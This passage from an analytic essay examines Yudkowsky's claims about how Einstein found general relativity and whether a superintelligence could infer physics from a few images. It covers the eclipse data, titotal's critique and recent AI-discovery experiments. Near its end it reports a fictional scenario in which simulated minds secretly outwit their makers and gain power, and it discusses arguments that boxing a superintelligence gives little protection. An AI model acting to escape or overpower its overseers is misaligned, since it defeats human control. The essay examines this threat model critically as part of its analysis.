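Yudkowsky's larger point, that Einstein worked mainly from known physical laws, agrees better with the history. Norton contrasts general relativity with Einstein's discoveries of 1905. Nineteenth-century experiments had led to a theory of electromagnetism in which special relativity was already implicit, and then-recent measurements of heat radiation contained the clue to his idea that light comes in separate packets of energy. No new data offered a similar clue to general relativity. Norton thinks the most important observation was that all bodies fall at the same rate, which physicists had known since the seventeenth century.

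Norton is more critical of the principles that Einstein credited. He divides Einstein's guides into two tiers. The first contains bold ideas such as the equivalence principle, the extension of relativity to accelerated motion, and Mach's principle, the idea that a body's inertia comes from its interaction with all the other matter in the universe. The second contains ordinary requirements, including conservation of energy and momentum and agreement with Newton's theory when gravity is weak. When the two tiers conflicted in 1912, Einstein compromised on the equivalence principle, and its original form did not hold at all in the Entwurf theory.

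Some of Einstein's bold ideas did not hold up. General relativity does not satisfy Mach's principle, which Einstein eventually abandoned. He had also hoped to make all motion relative by writing equations that hold in all coordinates, but in 1917 Erich Kretschmann objected that a sufficiently ingenious theorist can write almost any theory in that form. Yudkowsky's example of an accelerating room in a still universe belongs with these ideas, so his account stresses some of the less reliable ideas that guided Einstein. Norton does credit the equivalence principle with one vital clue, that the spacetime of special relativity is already a special case of a gravitational field. This let Einstein look for a theory of gravity by generalising that spacetime.

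The working requirements fit Yudkowsky's argument about the character of physical law much better, because they came from established theories supported by a great deal of data. Electromagnetism helped in the same way. Janssen and Renn show that Einstein modelled the Entwurf theory closely on it, and that much of the resulting framework survived in general relativity.

The same analogy also misled him. An electrostatic field is given by the rate at which the electric potential changes from place to place. Einstein treated the metric as the gravitational potential, so he defined the gravitational field by the rate at which the metric changes. In November 1915 he replaced this definition with the Christoffel symbols, each of which combines three such rates of change, and called the old one a "fateful prejudice". The known laws had a common character, as Yudkowsky says, but Einstein could not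 tell in advance which of their features gravity would share.

Janssen and Renn believe that Einstein got back to the equations in his notebook by putting this new definition of the field into the existing framework of the Entwurf theory. Norton gave more weight to mathematics in a 2000 article. He argued that once Einstein had lost faith in the Entwurf theory, he returned to the Riemann tensor because equations built from it hold in many more coordinate systems. Janssen and Renn concede that no conclusive evidence shows which step came first. They add that Einstein needed both the mathematics, to make the equations hold in more coordinate systems, and the physics, to make them satisfy the conservation laws.

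Einstein's own statements tend to support the mathematical account, but they changed with his circumstances. In the March 1914 letter to Besso, he complained that the general theory of invariants, the mathematics behind such equations, had only been a hindrance. In November 1915 he called his new theory a triumph of that mathematics. Late in life he insisted that only a formal principle could have led to the field equations. By then he was using a similar approach to search for a unified theory of gravity and electromagnetism, and Janssen and Renn think that such statements served mainly to justify that search. He never found the unified theory, so the method Yudkowsky admires him for also failed him for a long part of his career.

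### The "good Lord" remark and the 1919 eclipse

The story that Einstein would have felt sorry for the good Lord comes from Ilse Rosenthal-Schneider, a student in Berlin in 1919, not from a journalist. Decades later, she recalled that Einstein had shown her a telegram reporting the eclipse result, and that she had asked what he would have said if it had gone against him. Historians have questioned parts of her account. If it is accurate, Einstein already knew the observations supported him when he answered, so his answer is weak evidence of how he would have taken a refutation.

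He sounded less defiant that December in a letter to Arthur Eddington, who had helped lead the eclipse expeditions. General relativity also predicts that light leaving the Sun shifts slightly towards the red, and astronomers had not yet confirmed this. Einstein wrote that if the effect did not exist, physicists would have to abandon the whole theory.

Yudkowsky adds in passing that the eclipse measurement was too imprecise to be reliable and favoured general relativity "essentially by luck". The expeditions to Sobral in Brazil and Príncipe, an island off West Africa, produced three sets of photographs. General relativity predicted a deflection of 1.75 arcseconds at the Sun's edge. One telescope at Sobral gave 1.98 and the one at Príncipe gave 1.61. A second telescope at Sobral gave about 0.93, close to half the predicted value, but its images were out of focus and the astronomers discounted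 them.

In 1980 Glymour, the philosopher who raised the problem of old evidence, and John Earman criticised this choice, and many later writers repeated the criticism. The physicist and historian Daniel Kennefick has defended the astronomers, pointing out that a team at Greenwich remeasured the discounted photographs with modern equipment in 1979 and got a value consistent with Einstein's. Gerard Gilmore and Gudrun Tausch-Pebody reanalysed the 1919 data in 2020 and concluded that Earman and Glymour had made an error. The measurements were rough, but the astronomers had good reasons for their conclusion, and luck is a poor description of it. The same photographs would have counted against the Entwurf theory, which predicted only half as much bending.

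## How much a superintelligence could infer from a few images

On 22 May 2008, the day after *Einstein's Speed*, Yudkowsky posted *That Alien Message*, a short story followed by a commentary. He argues there that even Einstein wasted nearly all the evidence he had, and that a superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human's, would waste much less.

### The story

The story takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 on our scale and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. Stars begin to brighten or dim, one each second, in an order that makes sense only when seen from Earth. People write down the changes as a string of bits and notice that the bits come in groups of 32. After 16,384 bits the pattern nearly repeats, so they arrange the groups in rows of 512. The changes stop after 256 rows, or 4,194,304 bits, which takes about seven weeks.

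After years of work, two main theories remain. One is that the grid is a flat picture of objects in a five-dimensional space. The other is that it is a cellular automaton, a pattern of cells that changes step by step under fixed rules. To rule out theories that merely fit the data already seen, researchers show gifted students only the first 32 rows and check how well the students' ideas predict the other 224.

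A second grid arrives ten years later. Its first 128 bits are consistent with small movements in the five-dimensional space but with none of the leading automata. The third grid, after another decade, contains information about acceleration, and the physicists have to revise their equations. The fourth adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as they expect. By then they have worked out much of the physics of another universe from about 17 million bits. Humanity turns out to live in a simulation, and the story ends with humans secretly outwitting the senders and gaining power in their world.

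The humans in the story stand for an AI, and the senders stand for its makers. But the humans already have a world of their own and centuries of mathematics and physics. Readers objected in 2008 that an AI with only a few images would have none of this.

### The claim and the limit

Yudkowsky concludes that Einstein "did not come within a million light-years" of using sensory data efficiently. He claims that a Bayesian superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would invent general relativity by the third frame. The theory would be "under direct consideration", though "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis, compared to Newtonian mechanics". The superintelligence might even guess it from the first frame, if that frame showed a bent blade of grass. Yudkowsky thinks our civilisation would also think of general relativity if it had ten years to study each frame.

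Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit to what anyone can learn from a given amount of data. On average, one more bit can rule out at most half of the remaining probability, although a surprising bit sometimes rules out more. A repetitive message contains no more information than its compressed version, and a bit uncorrelated with a quantity provides no information about it. He objects that people hear of a limit and assume it must be close to what they are used to, when it can be far higher, as with the limit on a supernova's power.

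His ideal is Solomonoff induction, which treats every computable hypothesis as a program that generates the data. Each extra bit in the program halves its prior:

prior of a hypothesis ∝ 2^(−length of its program in bits)

If two programs predict the data equally well, their relative probability depends only on their lengths. A program ten bits longer than the other is about a thousand times less probable, and one fifty bits longer is about a quadrillion times less probable. No computer can carry out the whole procedure, so it serves as an upper limit on how much could be inferred from the data.

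### Three frames of a falling apple

Suppose that the webcam takes 30 frames a second and that the apple starts to fall at the first frame. In the three frames it has fallen 0, 5.44 and 21.78 mm. An observer can calculate its acceleration from the three positions:

acceleration = (21.78 − 2 × 5.44 + 0) mm / (1/30 s)² ≈ 9.8 m/s²

The observer must know the frame rate and the scale of the picture. Otherwise they can measure the acceleration only in pixels per frame squared, and the same value could come from a slow fall near the camera or a fast one farther away. Any three positions fit some constant acceleration, so unless the observer knows that the apple started from rest, they need a fourth frame to test whether the acceleration is constant.

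Near the Earth's surface, general relativity's corrections to Newtonian motion are on the order of GM/Rc², or about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, where M and R are the Earth's mass and radius, G is Newton's gravitational constant and c is the speed of light. Over a fall of 21.78 mm, the correction is roughly 10⁻¹¹ m, which is smaller than an atom. If each pixel covers a millimetre, the correction is tens of millions of times too small to see.

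The frames don't show curvature either. Curvature appears as a difference between the accelerations of falling bodies in different places, and the Earth's gravity weakens by only about three parts in ten million for each metre of height. The images are therefore almost equally probable under the two theories and leave the prior odds almost unchanged.

Yudkowsky's wording is compatible with this, because he claims only that the superintelligence would consider relativity. But the footage of the apple then contributes very little, since a mind that had already explored the mathematics of curved spaces could have considered general relativity as a hypothesis before seeing the first frame.

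### titotal's objections

In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), a computational physicist who writes as titotal argues that the passage is wrong or at least misleading. titotal takes it to mean that three frames would put Newton's theory near the top of the list, and that one frame of an apple and one of grass would make general relativity fairly probable. This is a stronger claim than Yudkowsky's words require.

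titotal grants that the first images are extremely informative. From two frames of a turning apple, a mind could notice that the points near the middle of the red patch move farther than those at its edges, and conclude that the patch is a solid object in three dimensions. After that the returns fall quickly. The 21st frame of a steady fall adds almost nothing to the first 20, and a 400-megapixel photograph taken in the dark with the lens cap on is no better than a cheap one. Yudkowsky's own remarks about redundancy allow for this. The real disagreement is about how much of an ordinary picture has any bearing on gravity.

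In Newton's theory all masses attract each other, but titotal argues that a video of two apples falling side by side would show very little evidence of this, because the apples don't visibly draw together. If they weigh 100 grams each and are half a metre apart, the force between them is under 3 × 10⁻¹² newtons, while a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons. titotal makes the resulting acceleration ten times too small by forgetting to divide by the mass, but the conclusion still holds, since each apple would move only about a nanometre in ten seconds. Henry Cavendish measured such an attraction in the 1790s, but he used balls of about 160 kg, a delicate torsion balance and an enclosure that kept out draughts. titotal's general point is that an observer has to isolate the effect it wants to measure, which won't happen by chance in a webcam video.

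The fall also has simpler explanations than Newton's, which needs an unseen body some 10²⁵ times heavier than anything in the picture. The ground might exert a constant force on everything, or the camera might be in an accelerating spaceship. The spaceship is an odd choice of alternative because it illustrates Einstein's equivalence principle. A mind that took it seriously would start where Einstein did, but the video would give it no reason to go further.

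Near the end, titotal reveals that both of the essay's pictures are computer-generated. The apple comes from a video and the grass from a 3D graphics project, and the programs that made them contain neither Newtonian gravity nor general relativity. One commenter argued that a purely Newtonian world couldn't produce apples, since they depend on chemistry. But a simulated world can have apples without chemistry, and an AI that sees only images can't easily tell which kind of world it is in. Others pointed out that a real photograph contains more information about physics, such as the way water droplets bend light. titotal answered that a webcam reduces the light at each point to three numbers, which isn't enough to reconstruct a spectrum.

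### Is relativity as simple as Newton's theory?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, challenged titotal's assumption that Newton's theory is the default. In ordinary conditions general relativity predicts almost the same inverse-square force, so observing that force doesn't favour either theory. Someone who starts with Newton's theory needs extra evidence to move to Einstein's, but Byrnes saw no reason why a superintelligence should start there. He thought Newton's theory seems much simpler to people partly because of how they learn physics. Einstein's equation is also short for someone who knows the mathematics of curved spaces, and Byrnes suspected titotal of counting the complexity of curved space but not that of flat space.

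titotal replied that nobody would program general relativity into a simulation of a falling apple, or even Newton's law of gravity. A constant downward force would look the same and run faster. Byrnes said that this confused simplicity with ease of computation. Physicists regard the theory of the strong nuclear force as elegant because its equations are simple, although they have no method that solves them numerically in every case.

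The distinction is sound, but it supports the case for relativity less than Byrnes suggests. Solomonoff induction ignores how long a program runs, but it counts the instructions that turn equations into predictions. If three frames are the only data, the shortest program may well be one that uses constant acceleration.

The two ended with similar views. titotal accepted that general relativity could be the simplest theory for someone who knew what Einstein knew about electromagnetism and special relativity. Byrnes agreed that the theory is much more natural with strong evidence for special relativity than without it. He said he was deliberately not defending the three-frame claim, which he said might be an overstatement. Their agreement supports *Einstein's Speed* more than it supports the webcam story, because Einstein drew on the known laws of physics, and three frames contain hardly any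 of that knowledge.

### From laws to pixels

In Solomonoff induction a hypothesis has to generate the actual pixels, so besides the laws of physics it must specify a planet with an apple on it and a camera that encodes light in a certain way. A commenter under titotal's essay called these additions "bridge rules" and argued that they take far more bits than the laws. Because the method penalizes every bit equally, more complicated laws might score better if they came with simpler bridge rules.

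Another commenter thought there would be enough data anyway, because the laws might fit into less than a kilobyte while a few images contain megabytes. Nobody in the discussion had measured either amount, and raw file size overstates the information in a picture, since neighbouring pixels are usually alike. Describing the camera and the apple also takes about as much information under Newtonian gravity as under relativity, so it hardly affects the odds between those two theories. It matters more when comparing either theory with crude hypotheses that describe only a moving red patch.

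Even if the right program is the best one, the superintelligence still has to find it. There are about 10¹⁵⁰ programs of 500 bits, and the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so no machine could try them all. Defenders of the claim replied that a superintelligence would search selectively, for example by looking for symmetries, rather than simulate every candidate. One sceptic expected a machine with limited computing power to use an approximation that was easier to calculate instead. Nobody knows how much computation a selective search could save, and Solomonoff induction can't be used to estimate this because it assumes unlimited computation.

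### Tests with real programs

In 2008, a reader asked Yudkowsky for a proof of concept, which would involve building a limited version of the ideal reasoner and showing it the grass or the three frames to see what it proposed. Yudkowsky answered that an AI able to pass this test would be deadly unless someone had already made it safe. Tests of weaker programs can still show how much help a machine needs from people to find a physical law.

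In 2009 Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson of Cornell University presented a program that, according to Science Focus, learned laws such as Newton's second law from data on a swinging pendulum. A contributor to LessWrong, the discussion site that hosts Yudkowsky's posts, cited it in support of the apple claim. Another reader, Silas Barta, objected that the researchers had done most of the work by giving the program positions and velocities instead of video, choosing heavy parts so that air resistance hardly mattered, and telling it to look for conserved quantities. He compared this to giving it 89 of the 90 bits of the right hypothesis. Yudkowsky agreed with Barta and called the result "5% intelligence and 95% rigged demo".

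In June 2022 LessWrong ran *Contest: An Alien Message*, which challenged readers to work out what an unlabelled block of binary data represented. One reader worked it out and later described the approach under titotal's essay. This shows that people can learn a lot from data in an unknown format. But the solver and the setter shared the same mathematics and the same kind of computers, which the superintelligence with the webcam would not share with its makers.

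AI has since become far better at pure reasoning, which requires no observation. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Anthropic's AI, Claude, and the community behind the proof checker Lean certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. AI's record at finding physical laws in data is more mixed. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. It predicted the orbits in new solar systems almost perfectly. The researchers then trained it further to predict the force on each planet and searched for the formula that best matched its answers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r². The search returned a different nonsensical formula for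 each of five samples, including one that depended only on the cosine of a cosine of one mass. When the answers came from a simple method with access to the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law every time.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced much of this failure to the design of the network. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins with unrelated labels, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise during training to keep errors from building up. When their network could use 100 past positions, it represented the shape of the ellipse, as Kepler had, but when it could use only two, it represented the force almost exactly, as Newton's theory would.

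The network given more past positions also predicted better, so anyone choosing by accuracy alone would have chosen Kepler's description. Newton's law appeared only when the researchers built in the assumption that the two latest positions determine the next. That assumption is a general fact about Newtonian mechanics, the kind of knowledge that Yudkowsky thinks Einstein took from earlier laws. The researchers also had to know to look for force inside the network.

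In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, proposed training a language model only on knowledge from before 1911 and seeing whether it could discover general relativity. This experiment would test the argument of *Einstein's Speed* more directly than it would test the apple claim, since the model's training data could include special relativity, the equivalence principle and the Mercury anomaly.

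The independent researcher Michael Hla tried an earlier cutoff. His model card, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, describes a model trained on 22 billion tokens, or small units of text, from before 1900, and then rewarded for reasoning about observations that contradicted the physics of the time. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026) reports that Hla also gave his model Einstein's thought experiment about a lift. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta, but it mostly failed and often imitated the language of old texts. The thought experiment was itself a large hint, much like the help the Cornell program received.

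Keeping later knowledge out is also hard. Nick Levine and colleagues trained a model on text from before 1931, and 张 reports that it could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s. The software developer Simon Willison notes that the team took up Hassabis's question as a research aim, but a model with this cutoff can't answer it because its training data includes text from after 1915.

Zahavy argues in *LLMs can't jump* (2026) that language models lack a way to generate new explanations. He cites general relativity as evidence that discovery isn't a form of data compression, because Einstein had too little data to compress. Yudkowsky could reply that Einstein had the known laws of physics to compress. Failures by small historical models can't settle this dispute, because such models are weak at most other tasks too.

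AI systems do better when they can run experiments. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), from the British research funding agency ARIA, reports a test with five invented worlds, each with about five hidden rules. AI agents had up to 24 hours to investigate each world with simulated instruments. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found all five rules of the chemistry world, and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash found every rule in a world of causal relationships. Neither found more than three rules in the physics, ecology or genetics world. Scores had risen steeply over the previous six months, although ARIA counted only the best of three runs and did not penalise wrong rules.

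Those agents had been told to look for hidden rules. In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) didn't tell language models what to investigate. The models explored simulated worlds in which, for instance, heavier objects might fall more slowly. They left some anomalies unexamined and only partly identified the altered laws. A superintelligence limited to three frames of video couldn't choose its experiments. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) offers a way to measure how much that choice matters, by comparing agents that design their own experiments with agents that don't.

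### The argument about AI risk

The apple claim matters to Yudkowsky because, if a superintelligence can learn a great deal from very little, restricting its contact with the world offers little protection, and people can't count on slow experiments to delay it. titotal argues that some deductions are impossible for any intelligence without the right observations and equipment, but concedes that a real AI would have far more information than the one with the webcam. Language models already learn from a large part of what people have written, including work on general relativity. Whether they could work out something dangerous depends on what existing records contain, which varies by subject.

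A critic of the story added that its humans have a whole universe to compute and experiment in, and years to think about each image. An AI has only the hardware it can get from people, at least at first. The comparison therefore makes the AI's position look stronger than it would be.

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a more moderate claim, which doesn't depend on a superintelligence being able to infer general relativity from a video of an apple. They expect a superintelligence to need some experiments, but fewer than human scientists would, because it would learn more from each one.
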